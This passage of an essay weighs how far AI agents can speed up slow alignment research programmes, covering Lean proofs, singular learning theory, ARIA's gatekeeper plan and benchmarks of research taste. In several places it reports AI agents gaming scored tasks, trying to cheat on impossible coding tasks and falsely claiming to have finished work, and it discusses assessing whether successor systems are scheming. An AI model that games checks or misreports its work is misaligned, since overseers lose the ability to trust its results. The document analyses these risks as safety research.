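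Quick feedback may also become harder to get. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. A single three-day test would take roughly as long as the 150 or so half-hour training runs behind one of their results, which took about 75 hours of GPU time in total. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Shah expected the opposite, because he thought much alignment research could continue with short tests. He may be right about today's common failures, but the dangerous ones could take the longest to appear.

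Some of the work in a slow program resembles these experiments. In singular learning theory, researchers could score methods of estimating the local learning coefficient on simple networks where they can calculate the true value. Agents could then try hundreds of variants in a few days. A proof checker can play a similar role for theorems. But no one knows how to score a definition of what an agent "would have" done. The experiments also didn't ask agents to choose which problem was worth solving, a kind of judgement that a separate test, TASTE, examines.

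Researchers could invent a rough score for such questions to give agents something to improve, but this would be risky because the agents would be just as good at raising a misleading score. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI researchers may make mistakes that people aren't used to catching. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a hundred agents agreeing on a definition would be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent experts doing so.

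Automated experiments could still help slow research programs indirectly. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems, leaving people more time for vaguer, riskier ones. Agent foundations has so few researchers that even a handful of newcomers could make a difference, although they would need time to learn the field.

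## The mathematical parts of theoretical programs

When Anthropic's agents worked on scored alignment problems, some raised the score without solving the problem. A machine-checked proof is much harder to fake. The proof of a general theorem has to cover every case, unlike a benchmark, so an agent gains nothing by finding out which cases are scored. Searching for a proof also requires no experiments on trained models, so it takes little computing power. For these reasons, some researchers expect parts of theory to be easier to automate than experiments, even though Wehner's forecast ranked alignment theory last of ten research areas.

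### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics that dates from 2013. People or AI systems write the statement of a theorem as one piece of code and its proof as another. A small core program, the kernel, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this saves mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand that long proofs used to need.

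The kernel shows that the formal statement is true, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The code in the example looks right, but it allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it.

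A statement that is accidentally too weak is harder to notice, because it may have a valid proof. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than its user wanted.

Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things that someone who wants to rely on a Lean proof therefore has to check: that the proof passes Lean's checks, that it doesn't add extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the informal claim. Palomar is a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. Each entry pairs a proof of any length with a separate short file that states the results. A program checks that the proof establishes exactly those results, and a language model judges whether the results match a description in ordinary language. Tao stresses that this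 falls well short of human peer review.

Some statements are too long to check easily. In the autumn, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who had checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reassuring only because mathematicians already believed the theorem, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. Proving a new theorem about learning or agency would not give the same reassurance, because nobody knows in advance what should be provable.

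### Resolution's reasons for automating theory

Resolution launched in June as Sequent but renamed itself two weeks later because a new formal verification company was already using that name. Resolution took its new name partly from a method of generating proofs and partly from the resolution of singularities, a theorem it has since formalised.

Its founders give two main reasons why theory allows more automation. One is that theory helps people decide which lines of automated research deserve more work. They estimate that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an informal argument is worth hundreds. For example, agents might propose hundreds of ways to predict how a network will generalise. Testing them all would take a long time, but a theorem showing that no method of a certain type can work would rule out many at once.

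The other reason is that theory and experiments catch different mistakes. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are right, and a test passes every right result and one in ten of the wrong ones. After this test, 190 results remain and about 53% are right. After a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 109 remain and about 92% are right. People can then let more agents work in parallel without being overwhelmed by wrong results. The second test helps less if both tests tend to pass the same wrong results, as they might if copies of one model both derived the theory and designed the experiment.

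Resolution also predicts that one area of theory will supply another with problems. Research on heuristic arguments, which aims to explain what models have learned and to estimate the chance of rare behaviour, has produced conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Complexity theorists could settle these conjectures without first becoming alignment researchers, and perhaps AI systems could too.

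The founders hope to prove that, under certain assumptions about training, a procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. They are not trying to prove that any particular neural network is safe. Real training will not meet these assumptions exactly, so the founders call their own theories "toy". They say that even a formally proved result will always benefit from an experiment.

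### Formalising Hironaka's theorem

Singular learning theory relies on the resolution of singularities to define its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ. Let K(w) be how much a network's loss at parameters w exceeds its loss at a nearby minimum. For small ε, the region where K(w) < ε has volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means many parameter settings are almost as good as that minimum.

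Two models with only two parameters, a and b, show the difference.

| | K = a² + b² | K = a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings | One point | A cross, where a or b is 0 |
| Area where K < 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| Area where K < 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 |

The areas are for values of a and b between −1 and 1. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the region around the single point shrinks by the same factor, but the region around the cross shrinks only about sixfold. The centre of the cross is a singularity, a point where the set of best settings does not look like a smooth curve at any magnification.

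In a real network, the set of best settings is far too complicated for anyone to read off λ like this. In 1964, the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates always exists. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the version that learning theorists use. It applies to any non-constant function that is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near each point. In the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d, the function is locally a single product of powers,

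K = u₁^k₁ · … · u_d^k_d,

and the factor that converts volumes from the new coordinates to the old ones is

b(u) · u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d,

where b(u) is never zero. The coefficient λ is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/k_j, taken over all the coordinates with k_j above zero and all the points that the change of coordinates sends to the minimum.

For K = a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), with an area factor of u. Since 1 + v² is never zero, it does not affect the result, so k = 2, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the table. The cross is already a product of powers, with k = 2 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = 1/2. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses Hironaka's theorem to prove that λ has the same value in every small enough neighbourhood of a minimum, which makes the local learning coefficient at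 a point well defined.

Resolution formalised the theorem in Lean in September, and Clark (2026) quotes its account of the method in *Import AI 478*. A researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, a short one that people could read and a detailed one of 112 pages that broke the work into small steps and closely followed the existing literature. The researcher then gave the plan to an orchestrator, an agent that starts and directs other agents. Some of these agents did mathematics in ordinary notation, some wrote Lean, and others checked that the work stayed on track. In about a week they wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read around 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and wrote 300 million, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

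EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) adds that the researcher intervened about 30 times, or roughly four times a day, and that the code was substantially reorganised afterwards. The week-long figure therefore excludes both the planning and this reorganisation.

The agents were formalising a theorem that people had proved 62 years earlier, so they did not have to discover the argument. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards. By that standard, they judge some of the most impressive AI formalisations to have little lasting value. Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but Buzzard carried on with his own formalisation of a more modern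 proof. A team working on the densest way to pack spheres found it easier to start again than to clean up AI-written code.

Resolution says it has already used its library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it gives theory about sampling as an example of what it can now automate. Researchers estimate λ for a trained network by sampling parameter settings near the ones that training found, so a better theory could show when to trust those estimates. Resolution's longer-term aim is to use this understanding to shape how models learn, which it calls patterning. In late October, it expected to report more of the new theory in the coming months, but it had not reported a test in which any of this work made a model safer.

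The formalisation is strong evidence that agents can carry out a large, well-specified piece of mathematics with little supervision. It is weaker evidence about how fast the whole program can go. Formalising a known theorem reduces the remaining work only if the library speeds up later work, as Resolution expects it to. Agents that write new proofs in Lean can check their reasoning as they go and drop the parts that fail, but only if Lean already contains the definitions and theorems they need.

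Theoretical programs will not have to build all these libraries themselves. In November, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced 16 million lines of Lean covering a reference work of about 7,500 pages on modern algebraic geometry, the field of Hironaka's theorem. Researchers and AI agents can import its results into new proofs.

Deciding which results are useful still takes judgement. On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár released about 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code proves that singularities can also be resolved in positive and mixed characteristic, which involve number systems where adding 1 to itself often enough can give 0. Earlier in the year, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) offered only conjectures about one approach to this problem. Bhatt and Kollár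 do not say whether AI wrote the code. A language model wrote the accompanying explanations, which they looked at only briefly and do not vouch for. Singular learning theory does not need the new result, whatever its importance for geometry, because the theory works with real numbers, for which Hironaka's original theorem is enough.

### Proofs of new theorems

AI systems can also prove theorems that nobody has proved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*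 (杨, 2026), the key was a specially constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version in Lean the next day.

OpenAI had already released hundreds of other papers on October 6. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of that release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. One group concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another gives an upper limit of roughly n^2.25 on how the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows. The papers were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could have problems.

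These results are more relevant to slow programs than the formalisation of a known theorem is, because an AI system had to find the proofs itself. Some are also in complexity theory, a field close enough to alignment theory that Resolution plans to use it in its work on scalable oversight.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for the October 6 release. OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

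The model therefore solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems completely. If an unsuccessful attempt costs as much as a successful one, each complete solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. At the same rates, a theoretical program with 200 precisely stated conjectures could try all of them for $20,000 to $200,000 and expect to settle about 12. The program's conjectures might be easier than the 4,000 problems, since fewer people have tried and failed to prove them. The price of AI labour is not much of an obstacle for a program with such a backlog if it can get access to a model as good as OpenAI's, which was unreleased.

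Lean helped separate the sound results from the others. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. But Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, while its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the whole paper, but a hurried reader could easily assume it had.

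Many of the proofs are also hard to read. Avigad and colleagues call most of the explanations in the October release impenetrable. This matters because mathematicians often find their next question by understanding why a theorem is true, and a slow program may have many such questions left. It would matter less to a program that needed only a particular theorem. Some AI results have been much easier to build on. Avigad and colleagues single out OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, both of which other mathematicians have since extended.

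AI can also add to the remaining work by disproving an assumption that existing results depend on. In late October, OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logical problems take to solve. Researchers generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Computer scientists now have to work out which of those papers' conclusions still hold. An alignment program that relied on an unproved conjecture could face a similar setback, although it would be better to find out before transformative AI arrives than after.

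### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has already changed a theoretical program because of AI progress. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a three-step process to let another AI system act only within agreed safety limits.

1. AI systems and human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, together with a precise specification of what counts as safe. For instance, a controller might need to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
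2. Developers train an AI controller for the task in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a trusted program checks the proof. People deploy the controller only if it passes.

ARIA divided the programme into three areas: the mathematical languages and tools, the machine learning needed to use them, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped this approach could make it safe to use superhuman AI within 15 years.

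In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning area shortly before applications for its second phase were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have funded none of the applicants.

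Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the second version of the plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools that should let large numbers of AI agents write proofs together and let people review the results. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully. ARIA moved the money from work that AI companies would probably do anyway to work that they might not. This is an example of raising f, the share of the remaining work that AI can do, before the fast period begins.

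Despite AI progress, however, the programme moved away from its original plan. Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies around the world would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple also gave shorter timelines as a reason to choose applications that could have an effect sooner, such as a formally verified firewall. AI systems can speed up the search for proofs much more easily than they can speed up an international agreement, and a program that needs both is limited by the slower of the two.

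### AI in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations report much less encouraging results. In March 2026, two who work together said that language models were still most useful to them as a better search engine, for finding known facts they could use in their work. The models could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. When the two asked for anything new, the answers almost always used relevant-sounding words without making sense. They had tried often, with one of them attempting to give a model part of the work about once a day.

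Their later comments are a little more positive. They said coding agents had started to speed up their programming dramatically, especially for simple experiments, although the agents had mediocre taste and needed supervision. One saw no significant difference in the theoretical work with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol models, but had not tested them much. The other was still testing them and had so far found them better at things earlier models could already do fairly well.

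These are two people's impressions from before OpenAI's October results, and newer models might do better. But better theorem-proving might not help these researchers much, because they mostly wanted help finding the right statements, while OpenAI gave its model problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely.

Agent foundations has some precise problems, and AI systems have begun to work on them. One group concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine describes FairBot, a program that reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. A proof that both cooperate would make them cooperate, so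 Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The theorem also guaranteed a proof in the five-and-ten problem, but there it led to the worse outcome.

Levine reports that Duclaux and others have formalised this theory in Lean, with an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Like Resolution's formalisation, much of this work puts known arguments into a form that a computer can check. The system may also be useful beyond this, because it can work through many pairs of programs that nobody has analysed by hand.

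An open problem in the same area would be a better test of whether AI can add to the theory. FairBot may have to search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A more realistic version stops searching after proofs of length k, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large. Levine asks for an explicit threshold and suggests starting by writing two such programs in a simple logical system and computing the smallest k at which they cooperate. AI agents could attempt both the computation and the proof today. Levine also keeps a growing public collection of open problems in AI safety, many of them precise enough for AI agents to attempt in the same way. Even with an answer for FairBot, researchers would still have to judge whether programs that search for proofs about each other are a good model of the AI systems people will build.

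## The conceptual parts of theoretical programs

Theoretical programs are slow in large part because they require judging whether a definition fits real AI systems, which no proof checker can do. If this is still hard when the fast period begins, AI systems might propose thousands of definitions, and people would have no reliable way to choose among them.

### What the work consists of

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. His beliefs about how the ideas might eventually apply to real systems guide his choice of mathematics.

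Altair considers agent foundations research neither science nor mathematics in the usual sense. Scientists look for theories that explain what they observe, while mathematicians can study any set of axioms, whether or not anything in the world matches them. Agent foundations researchers want to understand something real that nobody has built yet. Altair thinks they already have the information they need, since they know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they don't yet understand what follows from it.

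Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. In 1936, Alan Turing published a mathematical definition of computing, which let theorists work out a great deal about computers before anyone had built a modern one. Altair hopes that agency has an equally clean definition. The critic suspects that computation is a rare exception, because people have failed to formalise many other concepts that seem just as intuitive. The critic adds that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Another commenter answers that most experiments are forgettable too, and lists successes that began with pure thought, including information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic replies that those ideas lasted because scientists later tested them.

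The critic's last point is hard to dismiss, and it matters more when AI does the work quickly. Computer scientists have had decades to find out whether Turing's definition was right. In the earlier example with m = 12, the program finishes two months before transformative AI arrives, so researchers would have little time to discover if its central definition was wrong.

### Hiring an expert whose work you cannot judge

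John Wentworth makes a more general case against handing the problem over. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. The expert may deliver something that only looks right, or ignore the muddled request and guess wrongly what the client wanted, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. He expects the main bottleneck to be the client's ignorance rather than the expert's ability.

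One objection is that this would rule out most office work. People hire accountants and engineers without being able to do their jobs, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. Another is that if people cannot recognise a solution to alignment, they could not trust a human researcher's solution either.

The first objection holds for theorems and for experiments with a good measure, but not for a definition of what an agent "would have" done, which may be nearly as hard to check as to invent. The second objection leaves out what researchers learn by working on a problem themselves. Someone who has spent ten years on it and seen twenty definitions fail is better able to ask for an answer and judge it than someone who wants one because the deadline is close.

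### Ranking research by how people can judge it

Carlsmith divides research slightly differently from the three kinds of work used so far, and ranks his groups from easiest to hardest to evaluate.

| How people judge the work | Examples | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| They see whether a number improved | Predicting text; making a model less sycophantic | Best, since the measure is exact |
| They use experiments or formal methods | Biology, physics, mathematics; testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective | Fairly well, with clear progress and wide agreement among experts |
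| They think and argue about it | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future; formalising agency; planning an overall alignment strategy | Poorly, with disagreements that last |

The ranking is based on how work can be evaluated, not how much insight it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Work can also move up the table when it becomes testable. Arguments about how AI systems might deceive their developers were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

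People also judge research by where it came from. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its writers' reputations and the reviewers who checked it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that their human colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but Carlsmith points out that they may not have the same reason to believe this of an AI system. They would then have to rely more on the work itself, which is hard to judge in conceptual research. Experts already disagree about which alignment research by humans is any good.

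### Using experiments to make conceptual work safe to automate

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. Like Leike, he wants AI systems that only match the best human alignment researchers, and he thinks that building them may not require major conceptual advances. He expects experimental research to be automated first. People could then use a huge amount of it to find out how to evaluate conceptual work. He suggests experiments such as these:

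- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory directly, can reach those results with the system's help.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice.
- Train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark.

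AI companies have commercial reasons to help, since they also want systems that can judge a business strategy or a plan for a new drug.

Each of these experiments produces a score, so they suit existing agents. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can improve a well-chosen measure within hours. But a method that catches 95% of planted mistakes might do much worse on natural ones, because whoever plants a mistake has to know that it is a mistake, whereas the errors that threaten a slow program are the ones nobody has recognised yet. Researchers also cannot test whether a method that works on problems with known answers will work on problems without them. A method that had worked in ten different fields would deserve some trust in an eleventh, but less if the eleventh were agent foundations, where nobody has a finished theory to compare with.

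Formal work can also help by showing that a definition is wrong. The five-and-ten problem did this for agents that reason by proof. AI systems could work out what each new definition of "would have" implies in thousands of similar puzzles and reject every definition that leads to an absurd choice. A definition that survived could still fail in a puzzle nobody has thought of. But people would have only ten candidates to judge instead of a thousand, and would be more likely to judge them well.

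Carlsmith's plan also takes time, because the experiments have to come before the conceptual work they make trustworthy. A purely conceptual program in the earlier example has m = 12, a two-year fast period and ten years until transformative AI arrives. If researchers spend the first fast year learning how to evaluate AI's conceptual work, the speedup adds 11 years of progress instead of 22, and the program ends with 21 of the 30 years it needs. To finish in the one remaining year, it would have to go 21 times as fast as today. Carlsmith lists a shortage of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail.

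### Errors that survive review

Alignment may be harder to automate than string theory even if the experiments go well, because of a problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. They imagine a chain of AI systems, each of which helps people study the next. At each step, people and AI systems produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, people use the system to study the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that fails while everyone believes it has succeeded, and they set aside deliberate sabotage and failures that everyone recognizes.

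Their argument starts from two hard-to-supervise tasks in every such assessment. The first is interpreting the available measurements. Researchers can measure only substitutes for alignment, such as a system's honesty in tests or the behaviour of weaker models, so somebody has to judge how far the results apply to the real system. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

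An invented example shows how much the second task can matter. Suppose people initially think the next system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though no single paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could find.

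People make errors in such tasks too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, without good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might give the file for a secret test a name that tells the tested model it is a test for scheming.
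- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between hundreds of results are difficult to keep track of.
- Some correct arguments about superhuman systems may be beyond people's understanding, so people could not tell them from incorrect ones.
- Copies of one model share blind spots, so they tend to be wrong together.

For now, many of the errors are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. This behavior is obvious when someone knows the task is impossible, but nobody knows which research questions are impossible.

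In most sciences, researchers eventually find errors because later work that depends on the mistaken result fails. Physicists abandoned the aether after experiments and then special relativity undermined it, and the delay did no great harm. But researchers may find an alignment error only when people deploy a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to get hard-to-supervise tasks right the first time, and that training them on human ratings cannot achieve this because the ratings contain the same errors.

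That leaves two remedies, which are close to Carlsmith's. The first is generalisation. Developers could train an agent on a task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing new tests that reveal dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. The second is scalable oversight. For instance, developers could break a question into parts that people can judge, or have two AI systems debate it. Some parts would still need difficult judgement, such as how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model provides about the next real system. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when each is a probability and the uncertainties are correlated.

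Bowkis and colleagues propose to study both remedies on tasks that only an expert can judge, and on finished projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Carlsmith suggests nearly the same experiments, and he and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mostly about how much reassurance a good result would give.

Their argument applies to some slow programs more than others. Researchers can test singular learning theory's account of how networks generalise on small, harmless networks and correct it when it fails, which gives them some of the safe feedback that a final safety assessment lacks. The theory might also help with the first remedy, because Bowkis and colleagues say that understanding how generalisation works is one way to trust generalisation from easy tasks to hard ones, and they name learning theory as a possible route. Agents could therefore do the checkable parts of singular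 learning theory first, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust agents with vaguer questions. Agent foundations has fewer easy tests of this sort, and a flaw in its definitions might stay hidden until somebody relied on them.

### Whether AI can recognise good research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the best direct test of AI judgement in this field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience were recruited to judge them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and the model being tested has to pick the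 proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. Most other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time, based on comparing the labels with scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

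Some of Fable 5's failures occurred because models judged how well each proposal answered the question Claude had written it for, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, far below chance. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Those pairs are too few for the improvement to close the gap with people, but it suggests that part of the problem is a tendency that developers could train away. Fable 5 also did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

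Being good at other work does not seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. With 92 pairs, a model's score can be off by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of individual models means little.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of judgement. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better and that experts make mistakes independently. Two equally good experts who agree 77% of the time are then each right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would also match the experts' labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. If the experts make the *same* mistakes, however, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Nineteenth-century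 physicists, for example, would probably have agreed quite well about proposals for studying the aether, which does not exist.

Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Transcripts suggest that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Talking is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. All the proposals were for experiments, and nobody has run a similar test on theoretical ones.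 Judging a new definition of agency, for example, is probably harder for both people and models.

Models seem to be better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. In the largest, a model rates 1,461 objections to short texts on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and its ratings are compared with those of experts. The other two test whether the model's beliefs are consistent and whether it can reason about decisions that involve copies of itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where random guessing scores 0 and the highest realistic score is about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the limit of the largest test in about a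 year.

This is the best evidence for Carlsmith's optimism, and the test on decisions involving copies is close to the subject matter of agent foundations. Fable 5 already gets 98% of those questions right. But they are multiple-choice questions that specialists can already answer, whereas the field is stuck on questions that specialists can't yet answer. In the largest test, one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so a high score mostly measures agreement with her, though other experts who rated some of the same objections agreed with her fairly well. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the paper behind that test, also found that letting models think before answering typically did not improve their ratings.

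Opus 5 was the best model on this index but scored near chance on TASTE. Finding flaws in an argument is apparently a different skill from judging which projects are worth doing. A theoretical program could therefore have people choose the research directions and AI systems look for flaws in every proposed definition.

Studies of research taste in other fields also suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out a project than at choosing one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a separate agent to write the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert to reach the same result, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. The problems were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure skill at choosing them. *Can AI Out-Research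 My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions people took but matched their concrete approaches far less well. However, this comparison gives no credit for a good idea that no human had that year. It tests whether a model can predict what a research community will do, but a program that needs new definitions may need ideas that its community would not have produced.

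### Putting errors into the example

In the earlier example with three arrival dates, a program counted as a success if it finished, even if its result was wrong. At m = 12, the chance of finishing was 75%. The 40-year case, where the program needs no AI help to finish, contributed 25 percentage points, and the ten-year case, where it does need help, contributed 50.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the results people reach on their own are right 90% of the time and the results that depend on AI are right 40% of the time. The chance of a correct result in time is then

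0.25 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.425,

or 42.5%. There is also a 32.5% chance that the program finishes with a wrong result. If nobody notices the error, people will believe it.

| | Right result in time | Wrong result in time | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 22.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| m = 12, AI-dependent results right 40% of the time | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| m = 14, AI-dependent results right 40% of the time | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
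| m = 12, AI-dependent results right 80% of the time | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

AI help nearly doubles the chance of a right result, but it makes a wrong result 13 times as likely. Going from m = 12 to m = 14 adds more wrong results than right ones. Doubling the accuracy does more good than the extra speed and also makes wrong results less common.

Whether the help is worth having at 40% accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong result does. In the ten-year case, where the alternative is no result at all, relying on AI is better only if a wrong result does less than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. At 90% accuracy, the harm could be up to nine times the good. A wrong theory might change very little if developers were going to train the system regardless, but it could be disastrous if it persuaded them to drop other safeguards or to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

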